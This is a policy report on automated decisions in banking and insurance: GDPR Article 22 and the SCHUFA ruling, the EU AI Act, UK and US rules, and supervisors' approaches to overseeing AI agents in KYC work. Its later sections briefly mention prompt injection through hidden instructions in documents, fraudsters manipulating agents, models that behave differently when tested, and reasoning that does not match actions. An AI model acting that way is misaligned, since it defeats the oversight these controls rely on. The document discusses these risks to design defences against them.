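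The consultancy Klaros compares the restrictions that followed. Bank of America can no longer freeze an account solely because of an automated fraud filter. Wells Fargo can't freeze one when a milder measure, such as holding a single deposit, would prevent further fraud. Klaros also points out that every fraud rule produces some false alarms, and that the CFPB hasn't said how many would make a rule "faulty".

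A bank could combine these restrictions by letting software hold the suspicious deposit immediately and requiring an employee to approve any freeze of the whole account. It would need staff available at night and at weekends, since a thief with the customer's password could act at any hour. In the rare cases when an employee can't act in time, the software could impose a freeze that ends after a few hours unless someone renews it. Customers would then regain access even if the bank had too few staff to review their cases.

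### Choosing which side to automate

Small insurance claims are good candidates for automatic approval because a mistaken payment leaves the customer no worse off. The insurer loses the money, so it also has a reason to look for the error. If it automated refusals instead, it would profit from mistaken ones. Laws that allow only clinicians to refuse health coverage follow the same logic.

Automatic approval is harder to justify for larger claims. An insurer can afford to wrongly pay a claim for spoiled food, but it can't afford many such mistakes on claims for burnt-down houses. It can still automate part of a large claim, for example by automatically paying for a hotel on the night of a fire while leaving an adjuster to assess the cost of rebuilding.

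Automatically approving loans is similar to automatically paying claims, but riskier, because a wrongful approval also harms the borrower, and the lender can't undo that harm by admitting its mistake. A bank that automatically approves applicants with less than a 5% chance of default is relying on errors being rare, because they are expensive. It has a better case for automatically approving a £300 overdraft than a £10,000 loan.

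Wrongly blocked payments are usually easy to correct, but some cause serious harm. A house buyer whose deposit doesn't arrive by noon could lose the purchase, and a traveller without another card may have nowhere to sleep. The software still has to block suspicious payments like these before an employee reviews them, because a stolen house deposit may never be recovered. But the bank can have an employee review these urgent cases first, even if a customer with a blocked £40 restaurant bill then waits longer.

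## The SCHUFA judgment and what the law counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone when they seriously affect someone, such as a bank's automatic refusal of an online loan application. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that such a decision can be made before the bank has considered the case.

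### The loan refusal and the score behind it

SCHUFA is a private German credit bureau. It scores how likely a person is to repay, based on the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court documents as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong.

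SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ challenged the rejection in a Wiesbaden court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret Article 22.

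The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan when the score is too low. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the CJEU's first interpretation of Article 22 of the GDPR.

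The judges wanted to avoid a gap in the law that would have left OQ with a right to an explanation but no way to get one. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank usually couldn't because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. The privacy lawyer Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 now falls on the credit bureau as well as the lender.

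The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, so the judgment didn't settle whether the scoring was legal. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, because the German provision covered the use of scores but not their production. The judgment came more than five years after OQ's complaint in October 2018, far too late to help her get the loan if wrong data was the reason she was refused. SCHUFA said it had already erased the disputed score.

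### What Article 22 allows

The CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a firm must obey it even if no customer objects. A firm can let software make a significant decision alone only in three situations:

- The automated decision is necessary for a contract with the customer.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the customer's rights.
- The customer has explicitly consented.

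The customer can then give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Where a firm relies on a national law, that law must also require sound statistical methods and steps to reduce errors, correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination. Automated decisions based on health data face a stricter test. An insurer that wanted software to refuse medical claims would need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

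Article 22 therefore doesn't require a person to check every refusal in advance. If one of the exceptions applies, a bank can refuse a loan automatically and provide a human review only to applicants who ask for one.

### Three lenders that use the same score

The judges didn't say how closely a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The first lender refuses everyone below a cut-off. Article 22 clearly applies to the bureau's score, because the score alone determines who gets a loan. It also applies to the lender's own refusals if no employee has a real say in them.

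The second lender's loan officers follow the score in 95% of cases. Article 22 probably applies to the score, because 95% sounds like "almost all cases", but that figure could describe very different practices. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 200 of them get low scores, and the officers depart from the score 50 times. If they approve 50 of the people with low scores, only 75% of that group is refused. If they instead refuse 50 people with good scores, everyone with a low score is still refused. The CJEU's reasoning was about what happens after a low score, so it fits the second pattern much better than the first.

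Officers who often agree with a score don't necessarily rely on it. Even if they study every file, they may reach the same answer as an accurate score 95% of the time. Only records of how they work would show whether they rely on the score.

The third lender treats the score as one of several factors, so Article 22 probably doesn't apply to the bureau, though this depends on how the lender combines them. Suppose it awards up to 40 points for the score and up to 60 for income and job security, and approves applicants with at least 70. Someone who gets no points for the score can't pass, however good their income and job security, so the score alone decides the outcome for them. And if software adds up the points and sends the refusal, the lender has made a fully automated decision, whatever the bureau's role.

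The legal status of the bureau's score depends on what each lender does with it. The bureau could make lenders promise not to rely on the score alone, but it would have trouble finding out whether their loan officers ever disagree with the score.

The lender's own decisions fall under guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 on what counts as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. The officer who phoned the electrician about the gap in income would meet that standard. An officer who only glanced at the score before confirming the refusal would not, even if the bank's procedures called both human review.

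### Explaining the refusal

In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was actually good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the bureau had broken the law by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Another court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the CJEU what the bureau should tell her.

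According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the bureau must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few customers could make sense of it. The judges suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If a bureau believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

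Such an explanation can expose an error that a reviewer would miss. Suppose a bank tells the electrician that it would have approved the loan if his monthly income had been £1,900 instead of £1,400. He knows he earns £2,100, so he checks the figures and discovers that the software has ignored his card sales. Wells Fargo's borrowers could not catch the error in their cases this way, because they never saw the inflated legal fee that led to their refusals.

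German regulators have fined lenders for explaining automated refusals badly. In May 2023, Berlin's regulator fined a bank €300,000 over a rejected credit card application. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* quotes the commissioner, Meike Kamp, as saying that affected people "must be able to understand the automated decision". According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, the bank was Deutsche Kreditbank and the customer had a good credit history and a high income.

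Hamburg's regulator, HmbBfDI, fined a finance company €492,000 in a similar case. According to its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit, and the company didn't adequately explain why when they asked. The regulator reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and improved its process.

These fines were for poor explanations, and they don't show that the refusals were wrong or that the lenders should have had people make the decisions. But customers with good credit were probably the most likely to find a refusal suspicious and complain. A wrongly refused customer with an average record might have assumed the refusal was correct.

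Credit bureaus face similar complaints. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the privacy group noyb has taken action against the bureau CRIF, alleging inadequate information and unlawful automated decisions, among other things.

### What the EU AI Act adds

Article 22 no longer applies once a person meaningfully makes the decision. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, regulates the system itself, even when the system only advises a loan officer. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk or setting prices for life and health insurance. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but most credit scoring profiles people, and McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026) explains that the exemption never covers systems that do so.

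The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude home and motor insurance from the high-risk category. They also exclude software that handles health insurance claims, because the Commission considers checking whether a claim is valid to be different from assessing a person's risk. An AI system that decides whether to pay for someone's treatment would therefore not be high-risk, while one that decides whether to sell them a health policy would be. A tool like UnitedHealth's nH Predict would apparently be exempt from the duties for high-risk systems if an EU insurer used it only to manage claims, but Article 22 could still apply to automatic refusals.

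The draft also excludes systems whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud when assessing credit, and systems that only set the price of a loan. It includes a credit bureau's scores when other companies use them to decide on loans, so a bureau couldn't avoid the AI Act by arguing, as SCHUFA did about Article 22, that the lender makes the decision.

Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and test accuracy. Lenders and insurers that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Before first using a system, they must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. A customer can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, even if a person made the final choice.

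Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. As the text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every loan. It requires separate confirmation of individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people normally have to check a match before anyone acts on it. For credit scoring, the oversight has to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and how the lender uses it. A lender could apparently comply with a human on the loop, as long as that person could spot problems and intervene.

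Article 14 also names automation bias and requires developers to enable the people overseeing the system to "remain aware" of it. Awareness may achieve little by itself, since professionals in the European Commission's own experiment followed a discriminatory AI just as often after a warning. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts too much of the responsibility on developers and doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides how long an officer has to review each file.

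### When the AI Act's duties begin

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and for life and health insurance pricing. EU lawmakers blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

Private companies' systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later sales of the same model. If a supplier sells a scoring model to one bank in November 2027 and an identical one to a second bank in 2028, neither bank would have to meet the new duties. A fault in an old model could therefore spread to new lenders without the oversight that the Act requires for new models.

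The exemption also gives lenders a reason to put off redesigns that would bring their old models under the Act, even after borrowers' behaviour has changed, as it did in the pandemic. It isn't clear how much retraining counts as a significant change. For banks that also use a scoring model to calculate capital requirements, the European Commission refers to the definition of a material change in the capital rules.

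### Different rules in the UK and the US

After Brexit, the UK kept Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with looser rules, which took effect in February 2026. A lender no longer has to show that one of the three exceptions applies to let software refuse a loan, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. It must still tell the customer about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

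The UK Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and firms assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make further rules on what counts as meaningful. Until they or the courts clarify it, a British lender that follows a score in 95% of cases faces much the same uncertainty as a German one. The consequences are smaller for the British lender, because it only has to provide the safeguards and doesn't risk breaking a general prohibition. The SCHUFA judgment isn't binding on British courts.

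US federal law focuses on the reasons for a lender's decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally tell applicants its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the main specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. A low score isn't a specific enough reason. The same rule applies whether a person or software made the decision, so a lender can't avoid it by adding a nominal reviewer. But the lender doesn't have to let a person reconsider the application.

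| Law | Can software refuse a loan by itself? | What can the applicant get? |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Only under one of three exceptions | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
| EU AI Act | The Act doesn't forbid it, but people must be able to oversee the system | An explanation of the AI's role |
| UK Act of 2025 | Yes, with safeguards and stricter rules for sensitive data | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
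| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Yes | Specific reasons |

Reasons for a refusal are useful when the lender's data are wrong. An American applicant who learns that an unpaid debt led to the refusal can dispute the entry if the debt belongs to someone else, and the credit bureau must investigate. Reasons are less useful when the data are right but incomplete. If a lender tells the electrician that his income was irregular, he can only agree. He needs to explain the broken wrist to someone who will listen and can change the decision.

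### For and against a right to human review

The electrician's case is the most practical argument for a right to human review. A model can't use a fact that nobody has given it, and a customer with an unusual history may have no way to supply that fact except by telling a human reviewer. The right also lets customers contest a decision, because knowing that the bank used the wrong income is of little use if no employee has to look at the correct figure.

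Supporters of human review also appeal to dignity. SCHUFA scores people by how similar people have behaved, and someone refused a home loan on that basis may want a person to consider their own behavior. Better accuracy doesn't fully answer this objection, because people can feel wronged by how a bank reached a correct decision. But the argument only supports reviews in which someone really considers the case, because a clerk's five-second confirmation is no more respectful to the applicant than an automated refusal.

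Opponents of human review point out that it takes time. If a person had to check every refusal first, applicants who could have gone straight to another lender might wait days for the same answer. This is a good argument against requiring review of every case, but a weak one against review on request, which delays only the people who choose it.

Inconsistency is harder to avoid. Two applicants with identical files may get different answers from different officers, and the one who argues more confidently may do better for reasons unrelated to repayment. At the Chinese small-business lender, decisions were worse when the officer and borrower came from the same province. A bank can limit the problem by requiring written reasons and having a second officer check some overrides, though this makes each review more expensive.

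The most serious objection is that a legal right to human review may produce only nominal reviews. Article 22 can even encourage them, because it requires a bank to offer human intervention and a way to contest a refusal only when the decision is fully automated. A bank can therefore pay a clerk to confirm the software's refusals, then claim that a person decided and that its customers have no such rights. The SCHUFA judgment makes that claim harder to defend when the score comes from a credit bureau, but a regulator still has to find out what the clerk does in practice. Lawmakers could remove the incentive by giving every refused applicant the right to a review, whether software or a person made the first decision.

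Review on request has the same weakness as insurance appeals, in that few people may use it. Suppose a bank's software refuses 10,000 applicants, 500 of them wrongly. If 10% of the wrongly refused and 2% of the rest ask for a review, officers examine 240 cases. If the officers catch 60% of the errors in those cases, they correct 30, or one for every eight reviews. At the same catch rate, reviewing all 10,000 refusals would correct 300 errors, but only one for every 33 reviews.

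Better explanations could narrow that gap. If they led 40% of the wrongly refused applicants to ask for a review, the officers would correct 120 errors instead of 30, even if neither the software nor the officers' judgment improved. The other 300 wrongly refused applicants would still not ask for a review.

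## AI agents in banks and insurers, and supervisors' doubts about case-by-case review

A loan officer who reviews a refused application reconsiders one decision, but an AI agent may take dozens of steps to produce a result, and a mistake at any step can make that result wrong. Some financial supervisors now doubt that people can check this work case by case, but the alternative controls they suggest can also fail.

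### How an agent opens a business account

Suppose a small import company applies for a bank account. Before the bank accepts the company's money, it has to find out who owns the company and whether any of the owners are under sanctions. Bankers call this "know your customer", or KYC. An agent could handle the application in five stages:

1. It collects the company's registration papers, its list of shareholders and the owners' passports, and asks the customer for anything missing.
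2. It works out who owns the company and checks each person's identity.
3. It searches for the owners' names on sanctions lists and in news about financial crime.
4. It writes a report that rates the risk and recommends opening or refusing the account.
5. It updates the bank's records and, if the bank allows it, opens the account.

In June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) for comment. According to the draft, financial institutions have reported that AI makes know-your-customer (KYC) checks faster and more accurate. Alain Otaegui of the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks in the EU, says in Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* that the technology to fully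 automate these checks already exists.

Each stage contains smaller steps, such as reading a date of birth or picking the right company from several with similar names. Suppose there are 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. About 182 of every 1,000 application files would contain at least one mistake. For 99% of files to contain no mistakes, the agent would have to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

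Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If most of them occur in difficult files, such as those with documents in several languages, more than 82% of the files will be correct, and the rest may contain several mistakes each. An agent may also notice an earlier mistake and correct it, and some mistakes, such as a misspelt street name, do no harm. But an agent that seems reliable at every step can still produce many faulty files.

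### Why the final report can hide an early mistake

Suppose the bank must check everyone who owns more than 25% of the importer, which has two shareholders, one with 70% and one with 30%. The agent misreads a blurred scan and records the second holding as 20%, so it never checks that person's passport or searches a sanctions list for their name. The agent then reports that it checked every owner above 25% and found no matches. The report matches the agent's records, so a reviewer who reads only the report has no reason to question it.

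A reviewer who opened the list of shareholders could spot the mistake in seconds. But the file may contain 15 documents, and the reviewer doesn't know which one the agent misread. Checking them all means repeating much of the agent's work.

If reviewers who read only the report correct 30% of the 182 faulty files, 127 remain. If employees instead compare the agent's work with the original documents after every fifth step, and each check catches 80% of the faults from those five steps, only about 39 faulty files remain. The improvement comes from seeing the original documents. If each of the four checks caught only 30%, about 130 faulty files would remain, no fewer than with one check at the end.

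Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, wants people to check AI processes at many points, not just at the end. An early check can stop the agent before it builds on a mistake. But a process with four checks makes the customer wait for an employee four times instead of once.

### What firms and experts told the Bank of England

In late 2025, the Bank of England held three roundtables on AI with banks and insurers. In a February 2026 summary, the Bank reported that the rise of agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several participants also thought firms couldn't go on validating models in the traditional way, by understanding how inputs lead to outputs. They wanted to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on the outcomes of whole AI systems.

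The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also run an AI Consortium of experts from finance, technology and universities. In the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members said that keeping a human in the loop could become harder as firms move agents from back offices into markets. One member expected errors to become difficult to detect and said firms might therefore have to monitor the parts of a system in real time rather than its outputs.

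At a June meeting of the Bank of England's Artificial Intelligence Consortium, members observed that a human in the loop "may not be practical in all contexts" and suggested more testing instead (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). The Consortium planned to publish a final report later in the year, but apparently hadn't by early December.

These are opinions from anonymous speakers, and many attendees worked for firms that sell AI or would save money by reviewing less. Neither the summary nor the minutes include data on how many of an agent's mistakes reviewers catch.

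A person can't practically review every action of an agent that makes thousands of trades or payments an hour. The argument against case-by-case review is weaker for business account applications, because until recently employees processed them entirely by hand. If an employee needs three hours to process an application by hand and 45 minutes to check an agent's file against the original documents, the bank can check every file and still save three-quarters of the employee's time. Approving each of the 20 steps separately would be impractical, since the agent would have to stop and wait 20 times per application.

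### Inattentive reviewers and missing records

A bank can give employees 45 minutes to check each file without knowing whether they use the time to do so. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about "glazed-eyed workers" who miss mistakes by AI models that are usually right. This worry is consistent with the experiments in which people checked less carefully when the AI was better.

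Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of agents makes the problem worse. Software companies tell users to double-check an agent's output but give them almost no tools to do so, and long use of automation wears down the skills that checking requires. In this position paper, which reports no new experiment, they ask developers to treat the needs of the person overseeing an agent as seriously as the agent's abilities. For example, the agent could link every statement in its report to the page it came from, so that the reviewer could compare the recorded 20% with the scan in one click. A bank could also have its reviewers process some applications from scratch to keep their skills.

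There is little public evidence on how often agents at banks and insurers made mistakes in 2025 and 2026. One reason may be that firms still give agents little authority. DIGIT reports that the most common agents in the 2026 British survey were for office productivity and writing code, and that only 16% of the firms that completed the full survey used agents for automated communication with customers. Firms may also be correcting mistakes without publishing them. A Consortium member suggested in June that firms should report AI incidents in a more standard form so they could learn from each other's failures. Without such reports, a bank deciding how much review an agent needs can estimate the agent's error rate only from its own cases.

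### Supervisors' positions in 2026

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told central bankers in June 2026 that firms probably can't expect a person to approve everything an agent does. Her examples in the speech, *Agents of change*, were trading and payments, where an agent may act too fast for anyone to approve each action. The speech gives much less reason to drop human review of loans or business accounts.

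Bank of England and FSB officials consider human checks of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before they used AI.

According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB's June draft applies this idea to agents by recommending "human-in-command", meaning that people set the limits of an agent's autonomy and oversee it at a high level. They don't approve individual decisions, because the FSB thinks this won't work for large numbers of them. The institution and its staff remain accountable even if other AI systems do most of the monitoring. The FSB offered the draft as a menu of good practices, not an international standard.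 DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) covered the final report when the FSB published it in October.

EBA officials ask for somewhat more human involvement. Otaegui says banks automating KYC and fraud checks should keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". For credit assessments, Merkeviciute says people should check the results. The EBA and the FSB therefore seem fairly close on compliance work, where both would let an agent act without a person approving each case, but they may disagree about loans.

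On 17 April 2026, the three main US federal bank regulators replaced their guidance on managing the risks of models, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The OCC says generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope of this guidance" because they are new and changing quickly. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), supervisors won't criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, so banks face less pressure than before, even over the models it covers.

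Under the exclusion, if an agent reads an applicant's payslips and passes the income to a traditional scoring model, the guidance apparently covers the scoring model but not the agent. A bank could validate the model carefully and still refuse sound borrowers because the agent gave the model the wrong income. Other laws still apply, including the duty to give reasons for refusing a loan. But American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers have to work out for themselves how to manage the risks of agents.

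### Limits on what an agent may do

A bank that doesn't review every case can restrict the agent instead. In June, the Consortium discussed "execution boundaries", controls that separate an AI model's reasoning from the actions that ordinary software then carries out. For example, the agent could recommend opening an account, but the bank's software would open it only after finding a completed sanctions search for every owner on the agent's list.

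The agent can't argue its way past a fixed rule like this. But the rule wouldn't stop the importer's application, because the missing owner isn't on the list. A better rule would also require the recorded shareholdings to add up to 100%. The importer's add up to 90%, so the software would hold the application until someone looked at it. However, the bank has to think of this rule in advance, and the rule wouldn't help if the agent recorded the right percentages beside the wrong names.

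Limits on single actions can also miss dangerous combinations. A bank might let an agent change a customer's address and order a replacement card, each of which is usually harmless on its own. But a fraudster who persuades the agent to do both receives a working card in someone else's name.

The bank can also let the agent take steps that are easy to undo on its own and require approval only for the rest. If only two of the 20 steps need approval, employees give 2,000 approvals for 1,000 applications instead of 20,000.

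This fails if the bank misjudges which steps it can undo. The bank can close an account it should never have opened, but criminals may already have moved money through it. It can reverse a wrongful refusal, but by then the importer may have lost a shipment because it couldn't pay the supplier. The employee who approves the account may also see only the results of the earlier steps, and would then miss the hidden owner as easily as a reviewer who reads the final report.

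### Tests, monitoring and stop switches

Before using an agent, a bank can test it with bad inputs, such as blurred scans, forged passports, names with several spellings, or a document with hidden instructions to approve the application. Consortium members recommended wargaming, in which people simulate a crisis or an attack to see how a system might fail.

As with random samples, if the AI processes 300 test files without a mistake, the bank can be about 95% confident that the error rate for such files is below 1%. That could still mean almost 1,000 faulty files in 100,000 applications. Real customers will also send documents that no tester imagined, and Breeden refers to evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. Test results can also quickly go out of date. Consortium members said in February that suppliers often change their systems at short notice, so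 the bank has to repeat its tests after every update it learns about.

Outcome monitoring can find problems that the tests missed, but it is slow for business accounts. The bank may need months to learn that an account belongs to criminals, and it may never detect the most careful ones. As with loans, the outcome data also leave out most wrongful refusals. Monitoring the agent's intermediate steps is faster. If the agent usually finds 1.6 owners per company on average and that drops to 1.4 in the week after an update, it is probably missing owners.

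When the bank finds a fault, someone has to be able to stop the agent. Suppose the agent processes 40 applications an hour and an alarm sounds three hours after a fault begins. Employees then have to recheck 120 applications and process all the new ones. If 30 employees each take three hours per application, they finish ten an hour, and the queue grows by 30 an hour until the agent is working again.

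Stopping an agent can do more damage than the fault if other services depend on it. In February, some Consortium members gave the example of a kill switch that shuts down one system and also impedes payments across the financial system. A bank can reduce this risk by building separate switches for different functions, so that it can stop the agent from opening accounts while existing customers keep paying their staff and suppliers. The bank also has to rehearse using the switches, since an employee who has never stopped the agent may hesitate while it processes more files.

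### A second AI as the checker

In its draft, the FSB expects that as banks use more agents, they will need other AI systems to monitor those agents and alert people when performance falls or an agent exceeds its limits. A second AI can open every document in every file at little cost, which few human reviewers have time to do. Its main weakness is that it may have the same faults as the first.

Suppose the second AI catches none of the faulty files where it has the same fault as the first, and 90% of the rest. The table shows how many of the 182 faulty files get past both.

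| Share of faulty files caused by a shared fault | Faulty files that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| 25% | 59 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 75% | 141 |

Two copies of a model would probably misread a blurred number in the same way. A model from another company might read it correctly, but it could also fail if the scan is bad enough or if both models rely on the same text-recognition software. Consortium members warned in February that AI systems can fail together even when they use different models. A second AI can also check less thoroughly, like the AI reviewer that looked up fewer figures when it expected few errors.

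A bank can make the second check more independent by giving the second AI the original documents but not the first agent's report. It can also have the second AI check a different source, such as the official company register, which might list the importer's second shareholder with the correct 30%. The bank can test how many faults the two systems share by inserting known mistakes of different kinds and counting how many get past both.

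The second AI can choose which files human reviewers look at, rather than replace the reviewers. If half of the faulty files come from shared faults, it flags 82 of the 182. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 818 correct files, employees have 123 files to review instead of 1,000. They can spend far longer on each one, and knowing that about two in three contain a mistake should help them stay alert. They never see the other 100 faulty files, so the bank still needs people to check a random sample of the unflagged files.

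### Accountability for work that nobody can follow

Holding an executive responsible for the whole process means little if nobody can find out what the agent did. In The Star's *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026), Tobias Adrian, a senior official at the International Monetary Fund, calls agents' loan decisions "a little bit black box" and asks how supervisors are supposed to assess them.

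The FCA still intends to rely on personal responsibility. According to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said it would hold bosses responsible through existing rules. These include the senior managers regime, which makes named executives answerable for particular parts of a firm. In November 2026, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

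Executives already answer for work they can't follow in detail. A head of lending can't know what 500 loan officers are thinking, but can write their rules, read their files, test their decisions and remove those who do badly. An executive can oversee an agent in a similar way if the bank records every document it opens, search it runs and result it receives. An investigator could then find that the importer's owner was missing because of the misread scan.

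One Consortium member thought that reading a language model's written reasoning could also help. But that reasoning may not match what produced the answer, so a record of the model's actions is better evidence.

The executive also needs the power to act on what the records show, for example by delaying a launch, paying for more reviewers or switching the agent off. An executive who signs an annual statement that the agent is safe without seeing any test results is in much the same position as a doctor who signs refusals in batches.

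Even real accountability may come too late to help the customer. If the agent wrongly refuses the importer an account, a supervisor might notice a pattern of such refusals a year later and penalise the executive. But the importer needs an account this week, so it needs an employee who can reopen the file and overrule the agent.

### How one provider's fault can reach many firms

An executive can be held accountable only for their own firm's use of an agent, but many firms may depend on the same supplier. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium Minutes* for October 2025, agents typically depend on models and infrastructure from a few dominant companies. DIGIT reports that the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships in the 2026 British survey.

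In June, the Consortium distinguished between fast and slow ways for trouble to spread. If a provider's service fails, many firms may lose their agents within minutes, and everyone notices. If the provider's model starts making a subtle mistake, errors can build up at many firms for a long time, and people may detect them only by comparing firms.

Suppose 40 banks use the same model, and each handles 500 business applications a month. After an update, the model misreads the list of shareholders in 0.2% of files, or about one file a month at each bank. An employee who finds the error will probably correct it and think no more about it. Across all 40 banks, the fault affects about 40 companies a month, and a supervisor who received 40 similar incident reports could see that they had a common cause.

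A shared fault also makes it harder for customers to escape an error by going to another firm. Suppose each of three banks refuses 2% of sound companies. If their errors are independent, all three refuse only eight in a million sound companies. If the same fault makes them refuse the same companies, the figure is 20,000 in a million.

Agents can also cause trouble together even when none is faulty. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November about agents at different institutions responding to similar information. For example, thousands of savers' agents might read the same rumour about a bank and move their owners' money. Together the transfers could leave the bank short of cash, but a reviewer checking them one by one wouldn't see the danger because each could be sensible by itself.

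The UK has a regime for supervising outside companies whose failure could threaten the financial system. It could cover AI providers, but Breeden (2026) confirmed in April, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that the government hadn't yet placed any company under it. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to include the major AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026.

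A bank can partly protect itself by keeping a second supplier, but participants in the Bank of England's roundtables expected switching to become harder as firms build agents into their main processes. The second supplier may also be overwhelmed if everyone switches to it at once. If 40 banks had to switch off the same agent on the same day, the importer could open an account only at a bank whose employees still knew how to open one by hand.
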